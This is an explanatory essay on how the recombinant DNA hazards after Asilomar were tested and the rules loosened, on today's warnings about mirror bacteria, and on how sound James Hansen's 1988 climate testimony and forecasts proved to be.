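Survival was the easiest step to test. Roy Curtiss developed weakened versions of the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. Talbot (1983) wrote in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that such bacteria depended on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and that sunlight and bile acids harmed them.

Researchers tried to establish one of these strains, χ1776, in germ-free rats and mice at the University of Wisconsin. These animals have underdeveloped immune systems and no gut bacteria to compete with the strain, so they should be unusually easy to colonise. Every attempt failed, and the researchers found no live χ1776 in faeces or tissue for up to two months afterwards.

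The results in people were less reassuring. The microbiologist Stuart Levy found that weakened strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than predicted. Other NIH-funded studies found that *E. coli* survived better than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on bench tops. Grace (2015) later reviewed the evidence in *The Asilomar Conference* and also concluded that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

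This reduced the margin of safety. If the true survival rate were a thousand times higher than the NIH standard allowed, a spilled millilitre of dense culture would leave about 10,000 survivors instead of 10. The risk depends on whether those survivors multiply or die out, and later tests suggested that they die out. Five companies that used or planned to use recombinant K-12 in fermentation tested it in simulated natural environments. The bacteria could not survive in any of them, according to *Environmental assessment of recombinant DNA fermentations*, a collection of papers from a 1992 meeting. The companies had a commercial interest in that result, but all five reached it in separate studies.

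### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of working with K-12. They included experts on infectious disease, a subject the molecular biologists at Asilomar had known little about. According to Talbot, the specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

Part of the reason is that a bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic. It has to reach a suitable part of the body, hold on there, resist the body's defences, do damage and spread to someone else. A splicing experiment usually added a single gene or part of one to a bacterium that already had thousands.

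The Falmouth conclusion applied only to K-12 itself, but the DNA might also move into hardier bacteria living in the gut. In December 1979 a member of the NIH's advisory committee complained that researchers had still not answered many of the questions raised at Falmouth. Levy's studies of gene transfer, for example, had not yet covered the bacteria that live without oxygen, which make up most of the bacteria in the human gut.

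### A mouse virus inside bacteria

The most direct test of the cancer fear came in 1979 from Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice very easily. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12, a type of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to stop. They then gave mice the live bacteria or the purified DNA, looked for signs of infection, and compared the results with those from the virus itself.

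Mice that received live bacteria carrying the virus's DNA in a plasmid showed no sign of infection. When the researchers injected the purified DNA into mice, some forms of it did cause infection, but far less readily than the virus itself did. Putting the DNA into bacteria had therefore made it less dangerous to mice.

Critics thought the results were evidence of danger, since some of the recombinant DNA had proved infectious. Their concern was reasonable, because bacteria can multiply in places where a virus cannot, and even an inefficient new route of infection might matter. But for setting laboratory rules, the right comparison was with the virus. Scientists already handled polyoma itself, so it made little sense to demand much stricter precautions for a less infectious form of it.

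The experiment covered one virus, one animal species and one type of bacterium, so it could not rule out harm from other genes, such as one for a toxin. Negative results also cannot rule out a low infection rate. If each animal's true chance of infection is p, the chance that n animals all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A test in which none of 100 animals becomes infected is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

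### Gene exchange in nature

Scientists had feared splicing partly because they thought it combined DNA from species that did not exchange it in nature. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which, as Grace pointed out, nobody at Asilomar knew. Many of the new combinations were therefore probably less new than they looked. If gut bacteria have been picking up DNA from dying animal cells for millions of years, the dangerous combinations that are easiest to make should have appeared already.

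The microbiologist Bernard Davis made the related argument that recombinant bacteria would compete poorly with wild ones, because evolution has already adapted those to their surroundings and extra DNA is mostly a burden. Laboratory experience supported this, since mutant organisms were usually feeble.

Both arguments concern accidents. A designer who deliberately combines several harmful traits can try combinations that have not arisen by chance, and can select for organisms that thrive. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than engineered ones.

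### How the rules loosened

The first NIH guidelines assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment and prohibited some experiments. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
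| July 1976 | The first guidelines take effect for research with NIH money |
| December 1978 | The NIH lowers containment for most experiments and exempts those it considers least hazardous |
| September 1979 | The advisory committee votes for a broad exemption for work with K-12 |
| January 1980 | The NIH adds a procedure for companies to comply voluntarily |
| By August 1982 | After revisions about every three months, many more experiments are exempt and fewer need prior approval |

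The 1978 revision also opened the process to outsiders. The advisory committee had begun in 1974 with only scientists, but the NIH now required at least 6 of its 25 voting members to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or public health. Anyone could propose a change, and the committee considered it at an open meeting after a public comment period.

Loosening the containment rules also tested whether the research was hazardous. If containment had been preventing illness, cases should have started to appear as laboratories removed it and research grew. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated any hazard. Doctors might have missed a rare or slow disease, but an epidemic of the kind people feared in 1974 would have been hard to overlook.

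Some of the scientists who signed the Berg letter had changed their minds about the risks by late 1977. They cited the Falmouth consensus and the lack of any sign of harm. They were also opposing bills in Congress to regulate their research, which gave them a reason to welcome reassuring evidence, but their conclusion has held up.

### What the precautions cost

The moratorium delayed two kinds of experiment by seven months, but the guidelines delayed some fields for longer. In 1977 researchers in industry could not do recombinant DNA experiments with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce many of the most important antibiotics, according to the *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977). The rules required P4 laboratories, which did not yet exist, and safety tests that would take much more work to develop. The letter also reported that industrial researchers approved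 of the guidelines' safety aims.

Local politics added to the delay. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the research. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

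There seems to be no good estimate of the total financial cost. It would have to include special laboratories, paperwork and the value of delayed discoveries, which requires guessing what scientists would otherwise have found. The dates of the early successes put some limit on how long the delay could have been. Researchers reported bacteria that made the hormone somatostatin in 1977 and insulin in 1979, only five years after the Berg letter. Work on animal viruses probably lost more time because its rules were stricter.

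The new rules also improved laboratory safety, a benefit that did not depend on recombinant DNA being hazardous. Molecular biology had attracted chemists and physicists with no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced scientists. The rules forced the newcomers to learn. Grace reported that Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both considered better physical safety one of Asilomar's most important results. The antibodies to SV40 in Berg's own staff suggest that ordinary laboratory work needed the improvement.

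### Was it a false alarm?

James Watson came to regard the concern over recombinant DNA as a false alarm. The evidence supports him on accidents with K-12. Talbot, an NIH official who defended the guidelines, conceded that scientists had at first overestimated the hazards, and Grace judged that the dangers had been "close to non-existent".

Berg and Maxine Singer defended the precautions as a sound response to ignorance. Their defense is compatible with Watson's view of the hazard, since a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. Berg also thought, as many did, that scientists won public trust by raising the alarm themselves. Twenty-five years after the meeting, Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that the meeting and its guidelines were "generally regarded as a success".

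Grace found that scientists still disagreed about whether the signatories should have known better in 1974, and knew of no strong argument for safety that they should have seen in advance. But the Falmouth experts seem to have relied partly on what was already known about how bacteria cause disease. If Berg's committee had consulted such experts early, the strictest rules might have been milder or ended sooner. The seven-month halt is therefore easier to justify than the restrictions that remained after Falmouth.

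Whether the Asilomar rules would have worked is a separate question from whether the warning was reasonable. Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was interested in Asilomar's implications for work on AI risk, asked whether the rules would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real. She concluded that we cannot tell. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. That halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster by about a month. The procedures would need to cut the rate more than a thousandfold to give a 90% chance of no escapes in ten years.

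The scientists might also have failed to respond if the news had been worse. They kept to the moratorium and deferred the most dangerous experiments, which suggests they could have extended the halt. But many wanted to get back to work, avoid government regulation, and keep science free of constraints. Grace doubted that a shared but unproven sense of moderate danger would have outweighed those motives. Since the hazard was negligible, the lack of a disaster is not evidence that the rules worked.

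### The warning about mirror bacteria

The kind of evidence that calmed fears about recombinant DNA may not be available for mirror bacteria, a hazard biologists are now considering. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life almost always uses only one, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making one, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported.

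People had discussed concerns about mirror life informally for decades, but nobody had assessed the risk thoroughly. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into it. In 2019 the organisation began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that included the risk from mirror life. The group that published the warning included two Nobel laureates and, as with the Berg letter, people whose own research the warning would restrict. Two members wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards mirror life.

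Their argument has several steps, which WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) set out:

1. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.
3. Most antibiotics would not work, because they fit only molecules of the natural form.
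4. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

Some of the concern about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, rests on measurement. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and DNA, and drug developers value them because they resist the body's enzymes and can escape the immune system. The same properties would protect a mirror bacterium, but no one can test a whole organism without making it.

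Growth is the most disputed step. A mirror bacterium could not use many common nutrients, because they have the wrong handedness. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that it would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising the alarm so early. Davis had made a similar argument about competition for recombinant bacteria, and it turned out to be largely right. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, explained the counterargument that a population without predators might expand even on scarce food, and that someone could engineer the bacteria to use more kinds of nutrient.

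The reassuring discovery about gene exchange does not apply to mirror organisms. Evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so mirror organisms have never evolved. Ellington may still be right, but his case has to rest on their biology, with no natural examples to check it against.

The 38 scientists claimed only that mirror bacteria could pose extraordinary dangers, but they asked that nobody create such organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the dangers are absent. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, had been willing to resume work once containment was good enough. One of the 38, John Glass, told Scientific American that none of them had thought of a countermeasure likely to save the biosphere.

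Scientists would give up less under this request than under the one in 1974. It does not cover mirror molecules for use as drugs, and chemists may be able to make enough of them without bacteria. The technology is also further off. BBC Science Focus quoted another of the scientists, Sebastian Oehm, as saying that researchers had neither the mirror-image ingredients for a cell nor a method for assembling one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away. But Church said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

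Much of the reception has been favourable. In February 2025, at a meeting at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, participants appealed against creating mirror life. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy had refused to fund such work. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. The signatories do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

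There is less agreement about what research to restrict before that point. Some scientists want to prohibit mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins inside a cell, but mirror ribosomes could also have legitimate uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and leaving the question of how to regulate such enabling technologies for further discussion.

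The United States has gone further, with a policy that ends federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research. The NIH announced it on 28 July in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the research losing funding includes work on mirror life, that scientists were divided, and that no government had yet banned such work by law. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It covers only federally supported research, although officials will consider ways to manage the risks of privately funded work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

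## Climate: what Hansen's statistics and model supported in 1988

Unlike the warnings of 1974, James Hansen's claim that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate needed evidence of both warming and its cause.

Few scientists disputed that carbon dioxide, methane, CFCs and some other gases absorb infrared radiation from the ground and keep heat near the earth's surface. Schneider told Congress in 1989 that carbon dioxide had increased by about 25% since the Industrial Revolution, almost certainly because people burned fossil fuels and cleared forests. Testifying the same month, Hansen (1989, *Climate Surprises*) estimated that gases added since 1958 were heating the earth by 1.1 watts per square metre, about half of 1% of what it absorbs from the sun. Scientists disagreed about how much warming the gases would cause and whether any of it had appeared yet.

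### The hearings that few people noticed

In 1981 Hansen and six colleagues predicted in *Science* that warming from carbon dioxide would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century. They measured that variation in standard deviations, which show how far a typical year lies from the average. They expected the warming to pass one standard deviation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s, according to a post by muoncounter (2010) on the website Skeptical Science.

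Congress heard similar warnings well before 1988. At a Senate hearing on 10 June 1986, scientists and senators agreed that the danger had moved "from hypothesis to imminent reality", according to *Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen*, Shabecoff's (1986) report in the New York Times. In January 1987 the geochemist Wallace Broecker told senators that harsh changes were coming whatever laws they passed. Hansen testified on a cold, rainy day in November 1987, and hardly anyone noticed. According to the notes to David Lipsky's book *The Parrot and the Igloo*, Hansen later said that he had shown the same maps in November 1987 as in June 1988.

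Afterwards Hansen suggested to Senate staff that a summer hearing would attract more attention. Senator Timothy Wirth held one on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought. In 2007 Wirth said that his staff had opened the windows the night before to make the room hot, but he withdrew the story in 2015. The weather probably did more than any new evidence to make the hearing famous.

### The claim of record warmth

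Hansen's group had averaged about 100 years of readings from weather stations around the world. The four warmest years were all in the 1980s, and the rate of warming over the previous 25 years was the highest on record. For 1988, Hansen had data only from January to May, which he compared with the same months in earlier years. He told the senators that 1988 would be the warmest year on record unless there was a "remarkable and improbable cooling".

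Critics mainly objected that cities had grown up around many of the thermometers and warmed them. Tom Karl, who worked on climate records at the US government's National Climate Center, and the British climatologist Phil Jones checked this against a large network of rural American stations. They found that Hansen's group had overestimated US warming by about 0.3°C. A rival British record, which also used ocean temperatures, was about 0.15°C too high.

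Schneider then assumed that the rest of the world had errors as large as the American ones, which was probably too pessimistic. This lowered the estimate of the century's warming from 0.8°C to 0.5°C in Hansen's record and from about 0.6°C to 0.5°C in the British one. City heat could therefore explain only part of the warming.

### Where the 99% came from

Hansen next had to show that the warming was larger than natural variation would plausibly produce. By 1987 the earth was almost 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980, and early 1988 was warmer still. Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) had estimated the natural variation in their journal paper, *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*. Hansen (2021), in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, gives the figure as 0.13°C, the standard deviation of yearly temperatures around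 their 30-year average. The calculation is short:

0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations

If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, a year that warm would occur by chance about once in 1,000 years. Hansen gave the senators a more cautious probability of "about 1 percent". He concluded "with 99 percent confidence" that the warming was "a real warming trend".

The result depends heavily on the 0.13°C estimate of natural variation. Hansen, Lacis and Ruedy (1990) gave two other estimates in *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate*, the published version of an April 1990 talk. The last column below shows the same bell-curve calculation for each of those two, and for a higher value chosen for illustration.

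| Standard deviation | Source of the estimate | Size of a 0.4°C warming | Chance of a year at least that warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10°C | Climate model with constant sunlight and greenhouse gases | 4.0 standard deviations | 0.003% |
| 0.13°C | Yearly temperatures around their 30-year average | 3.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.15°C | Observed temperatures with the long-term trend removed | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| 0.20°C | Illustration only | 2.0 | 2.3% |

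Slow natural changes are a more serious problem, because a 30-year average is too short to show how much the climate drifts over a century. When Hansen's group simulated 100 years with constant sunlight and greenhouse gases, the global temperature still varied by several tenths of a degree, and some trends lasted for decades. The model kept the heat carried by ocean currents fixed, so the real climate probably varied more. The earth had cooled between about 1940 and 1970, and in 1990 Hansen still could not say whether the cause was random fluctuation or a slightly dimmer sun.

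A run of warm years is better evidence than a single one, and Hansen had four record years in a decade. But warm years also tend to cluster when the climate drifts naturally. His 1% estimate was reasonable for year-to-year fluctuations but probably too low for slower ones.

### From a real trend to a greenhouse cause

Hansen did not quantify his "high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases had caused the warming. He argued that its size and pattern matched what those gases should have produced.

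The expected size came from his group's climate model, which divided the earth's surface into boxes of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude. The group simulated the climate from 1958 onwards under three scenarios, which the chart captions reprinted in Salem Press' *James Hansen Makes the Case for Climate Change* define as follows.

| Scenario | Assumption about greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
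| A | Emissions keep growing by about 1.5% a year |
| B | Emissions stay at about their current rate |
| C | Emissions fall drastically between 1990 and 2000, and the gases stop accumulating |

The scenarios differ mostly after 1988, so they mattered more to the forecast than to the question of whether warming had begun. About earlier years, Hansen said only that the expected and observed warming were "of the same magnitude".

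This test was fairly easy to pass, because many different amounts of warming would have fitted. By Hansen's figures, the gases added since 1958 had a little more than a quarter of the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. The Charney panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling therefore implies an eventual warming of roughly 0.4 to 1.2°C, and the oceans would delay part of it. The match was poorer over the whole century. Schneider reported that most models predicted at least 1°C of warming, about twice the warming in the corrected observations.

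The pattern of warming could distinguish between causes better than its size could. A brighter sun should warm both the ground and the stratosphere, while more greenhouse gas should warm the ground and cool the stratosphere. Hansen had data suggesting the latter, though this evidence was not conclusive because ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. The data also suggested more warming over land than over open ocean, at high latitudes than near the equator, and in winter than in summer. Hansen warned that in all these cases the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge", that some details did not exactly match the greenhouse effect, and that other factors were certainly affecting the climate.

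He nevertheless told the senators that, in his opinion, "the greenhouse effect has been detected". His journal paper, published that August, was more cautious and predicted that the warming would become clearly identifiable in the 1990s. He also knew that he was going further than his colleagues would. At a NASA meeting on the morning of the hearing, an official, Ichtiaque Rasool, said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a scientist who was about to do so.

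### How the 99% moved from the trend to the cause

Reporters misinterpreted Hansen's 1% figure almost immediately. Associated Press (1988) reported that there was "only a 1 percent chance that he is wrong" in blaming the warming on man-made gases. In the transcript, the 1% is the probability that warming that large would occur by chance.

The New York Times made the same change in its front-page story, writing that Hansen was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the trend. Further down, the story quoted his actual words about "a high degree of confidence" (story reprinted by the free-market blog MasterResource). Craig (2008) wrote in Columbia University's alumni magazine that Hansen had been 99% certain that pollution was warming the earth and "causing droughts and heat waves".

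The testimony made this mistake easy. Hansen gave the 99% and then, a few sentences later, used the remaining 1% to argue that the match with the greenhouse effect was significant. He doesn't seem to have minded the result. In his memoirs he praised the Times story for accurately conveying his intended message, and explained that he had meant both confidence phrases as an ordinary person would understand them. But when he summarised his testimony for a journalist in 1989, he again gave 99% for the trend and only "high degree of confidence" for the cause.

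### Why a 1% chance of accident is not 99% certainty about the cause

Even if the 1% were exactly right, it would be the chance of seeing such a warming if greenhouse gases had not yet had a noticeable effect, not the chance that they had no such effect. To find the chance that greenhouse gases caused the warming, one also needs to know how likely that explanation was before looking at the data, and how often greenhouse warming would produce data like these.

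Imagine 1,000 planets, with numbers invented for the purpose. Greenhouse gases have already warmed 500 of them noticeably, and half of those, 250, show data like Hansen's. The other 500 have had no noticeable greenhouse warming, but 1% of them, 5 planets, show the same data by accident. An astronomer who finds such data on a planet can then work out the odds:

250 ÷ (250 + 5) ≈ 98%

This is close to 99%, but only because the two explanations started out equally likely. Suppose instead that greenhouse gases had noticeably warmed only 100 of the planets. Then 50 of those would show the data, along with 9 of the other 900:

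50 ÷ (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

The answer also changes if natural variation is larger than Hansen assumed. If natural variation alone produced such data 5% of the time, the two results would fall to about 91% and 53%.

In 1988, scientists had good reasons to start with a probability well above 10%. They had measured the increase in greenhouse gases and understood how the gases trapped heat, and Hansen wrote that he had expected warming at about the observed rate. Schneider thought this physics was a stronger reason for concern than the temperature record. Someone who agreed with him could reasonably have been very confident about the cause, but mostly because of the physics rather than Hansen's 99% figure.

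The 1% figure also covered only random fluctuations. A change in the sun could produce a real warming trend without any increase in greenhouse gases. Satellites had found that sunlight varied by only about 0.1%, too little to explain the warming, but those measurements went back only to the late 1970s. In 1990, the IPCC made the same distinction between a warming trend and its cause.

### Hot summers and the drought of 1988

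Hansen's claim about hot summers depended on the model more than his other claims did. He counted a summer as hot if it would have been among the warmest third between 1950 and 1980, so the chance in that period was 33%. In the model, the chance rose to between 55 and 70% for Washington in the 1990s. For the late 1980s he estimated 40 to 60%, and he believed ordinary people could notice the change.

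Summers in a single city would have provided little evidence of such a change. If the true chance of a hot summer were still one in three and each summer were independent, the chance of five or more hot summers in the next ten would be about 21%. A resident could easily mistake luck for a changing climate, or the reverse. Hansen's maps showed that local temperatures still varied by more than the greenhouse effect had changed them, and that in any given month the area cooler than normal was almost as large as the area warmer than normal.

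The Associated Press reported in the first sentence of its story that Hansen did not blame the drought on the greenhouse effect, but most other outlets reported that he did. Three days after the hearing, he took two large dice to a television interview. One had two red sides to represent the old odds of a hot summer, and the other had four to represent the odds at the end of the century.

Hansen had given reporters some reason for the confusion. He suggested in his testimony that the Atlantic would warm more slowly than the land, which would create high pressure along the east coast and send hot air into the Midwest and Southeast. His model could not simulate changes in ocean currents and was too coarse to analyse a regional effect like this reliably. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious and insisted that the drought had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect.

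Broecker asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen refused, although he thought that Namias was partly right and that discussing the air currents had been a mistake. He rejected Namias's claim that there was no connection at all, and he feared that admitting even a minor flaw would cast doubt on his main conclusions. Molina and Rowland had done the opposite in 1976, when they published a correction that weakened their own warning. Hansen later repeated in a letter to the New York Times that the greenhouse effect only changed the odds of drought.

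Kevin Trenberth and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research soon traced the drought to unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific, which may have pushed storms away from the United States. They also wrote that the greenhouse effect might make droughts more likely, which was close to what Hansen had told the Senate, but newspapers presented the Pacific explanation as refuting him.

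### The public response

Within weeks of the hearing, several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. Newsweek put the greenhouse effect on its cover in July 1988, and in August George Bush, then running for president, promised to use "the White House effect" against it. Of Americans polled in 1989, 79% had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, according to the historian Spencer Weart, as quoted in The Parrot and the Igloo.

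The hearing probably contributed to this, but no one can separate its influence from the drought's. The polls were also eight years apart. Hansen's November testimony contained much of the same science but had almost no public effect.

### The altered testimony of 1989

Hansen was due to testify again on 8 May 1989, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. As a government employee he had to submit his text for review. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required three changes:

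- It added a paragraph, written as if by Hansen, stressing that his conclusions about drought, storms and temperature were "not reliable predictions" but estimates from evolving models.
- It added a sentence stating that scientists did not know how much natural processes and human activity had each contributed to the growth of the gases.
- It rewrote a passage on policy. Hansen had written that many ways to slow the growth of carbon dioxide already made economic and environmental sense. In OMB's version, any such policy should make sense apart from concern about the greenhouse effect.

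Hansen objected, but OMB agreed only to exclude CFCs from the added sentence, since they have no natural source. Hansen then faxed Gore to suggest a question about the added paragraph. The New York Times reported the dispute on the morning of the hearing.

Gore asked why the testimony contradicted itself, and Hansen answered that he had not written the contradictory paragraph. He accepted that officials could review his policy statements, but not that they could change his scientific conclusions. He conceded that the added sentence about natural and human sources was scientifically correct, though he would not have included it. When Gore accused the administration of being afraid of the truth, Hansen interrupted to say, "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion."

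Some of the caution in OMB's paragraph was reasonable. Hansen told the hearing that models could not accurately predict local climate, and another witness, the modeller Jerry Mahlman, put the odds of more drought in the middle of continents at only two in three. Hansen thought it much more likely because he believed the result followed from basic physics and would hold up as models improved. The senators could have weighed that disagreement if each scientist had spoken for himself. Instead, OMB made Hansen appear to disown his conclusion, even though he had already stated in his text that it did not represent a scientific consensus.

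The affair seems to have influenced policy. Within a week the New York Times reported that President Bush would call a meeting on global warming and that the United States would seek a treaty. Hansen credits the publicity Gore created, while the writer Nathaniel Rich credits discussions between two of Bush's advisers.

### What Hansen's colleagues objected to

On the evening of the hearing, Hansen drove to Amherst, Massachusetts, for a workshop on his 1988 testimony. Richard Kerr, a reporter for *Science*, also attended, and his article, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", appeared on 2 June. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022) calls it a good article with a bad title.

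Kerr concluded that Hansen's critics did not believe he was "demonstrably wrong", although the article's title suggested that climate scientists thought he was wrong. They objected that he left out the qualifications that such imprecise models required. One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people at the meeting would say that greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Hansen selected these quotations for his memoirs, and they favour him, though he also acknowledged that Kerr had reported unanimous criticism of the testimony.

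Most of the dispute at Amherst was therefore about how certain Hansen had sounded. He thought scientists were too cautious because they could lose funding or have papers rejected for raising a false alarm, but not for staying silent. These incentives may well have kept some scientists from telling Congress what they privately believed. His critics' complaint was still fair, because his testimony left many people thinking he was 99% sure what had caused the warming.

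Other critics doubted the conclusion itself. In January 1989 a study found no warming trend in the 48 contiguous states since 1895, and the New York Times put it on its front page. Those states cover 1.5% of the globe, so their trend could easily differ from the global average. Hansen and Karl compared several records and found that the same area had warmed by 0.26°C per century between 1900 and 1987, about half the global rate.

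Andrew Solow, who questioned only the cause of the warming, had a stronger objection. He removed the long-term trend from the global record before looking for a human influence. Hansen called this an arbitrary assumption, and it does risk discarding the change that greenhouse gases would produce. But the earth had begun to warm before industry released most of the gases, so attributing the whole trend to them also went beyond the evidence.

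Hansen told Kerr that the signal was so weak that "anyone can disagree with me". Schneider shared Hansen's concern and thought a warming of several degrees within 50 years was more likely than not. But he told Congress that scientists would need another decade or two to be sure they had detected the greenhouse effect, because they had to see whether the warmth of the 1980s would continue.

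## Climate: how the 1988 claims and forecasts turned out

Later evidence has supported Hansen's claim that greenhouse warming had begun by 1988. But the best-known forecasts he showed the senators were too warm, mostly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

### Had greenhouse warming emerged by 1988?

Scientists now know much more about how temperatures would have varied without human influence. In 2018 RealClimate, a website written by climate scientists, compared the temperature record with simulations that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun. Measured temperatures had been above the natural range since about 1978. Even if natural variation were twice as large as in the simulations, every year after 1985 would still be more than three standard deviations warmer than expected from natural influences alone.

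This comparison answers the main objection to Hansen's statistics, that he had underestimated slow natural changes. It is not fully independent, because the simulations came from a later model built at his old institute. It is good evidence that he was correct, but it relied on thirty years of research that he did not have, so it cannot show that the evidence of 1988 justified his confidence. RealClimate conceded that he had gone out "on a little bit of a limb".

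The IPCC took much longer to reach the same view.

| IPCC report | Years after the testimony | Conclusion about the cause of the warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 | It could be natural; unequivocal detection of the greenhouse effect is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | 7 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | 13 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the past 50 years' warming (a probability above 66%) |
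| 2007 | 19 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century (above 90%) |
| 2013 | 25 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the main cause since then (above 95%) |
| 2021 | 33 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

Hansen's "high degree of confidence" is closer to the panel's wording in 2007 than in 1995, although the panel's 2007 claim was larger because it covered most of the warming. Readers who thought his 99% referred to the cause of the warming credited him with a certainty that the panel did not express until 2021.

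### Emissions and the model's response

A climate forecast combines a guess about future emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. If the forecast turns out wrong, the error may lie in the guess, the model or both.

Climate scientists separate errors in a forecast's inputs from errors in its model by using a quantity called forcing, the change that a gas or other influence makes to the earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Soon after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, for example, Hansen's group predicted that the volcano's particles would cool the earth by 0.5°C, but the cooling peaked at about 0.3°C. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group had assumed a peak forcing of −4.5 watts, and satellite data later showed that it was −3. A model given the corrected figure produced a cooling of 0.3°C.

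The 1988 scenarios had a similar problem. RealClimate compared their warming trends and forcing with what happened after 1984, roughly when Hansen's group ran the simulations.

| | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Growth in forcing compared with the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | Almost twice as large |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 20 to 30% too large |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C | About 40% too small |
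| Observed | 0.19 to 0.21°C | |

Scenarios A and B were quite accurate about carbon dioxide but had too much methane and far too many CFCs. Hansen's group had designed them in 1983, before governments agreed to control CFCs. The extra CFCs alone nearly accounted for Scenario B's excess forcing.

### The 2020 evaluation of old models

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They then repeated the comparison with the warming divided by the forcing:

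implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre and the temperature by 0.5°C, for example, the implied warming would be 1.85°C. This is lower than climate sensitivity, because the oceans would still be warming.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four were too warm, including Scenarios A and B, and three were too cool, including Scenario C. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. The standard was fairly lenient, because to count as consistent, a projection needed only a 95% range for the difference between model and observations that included zero.

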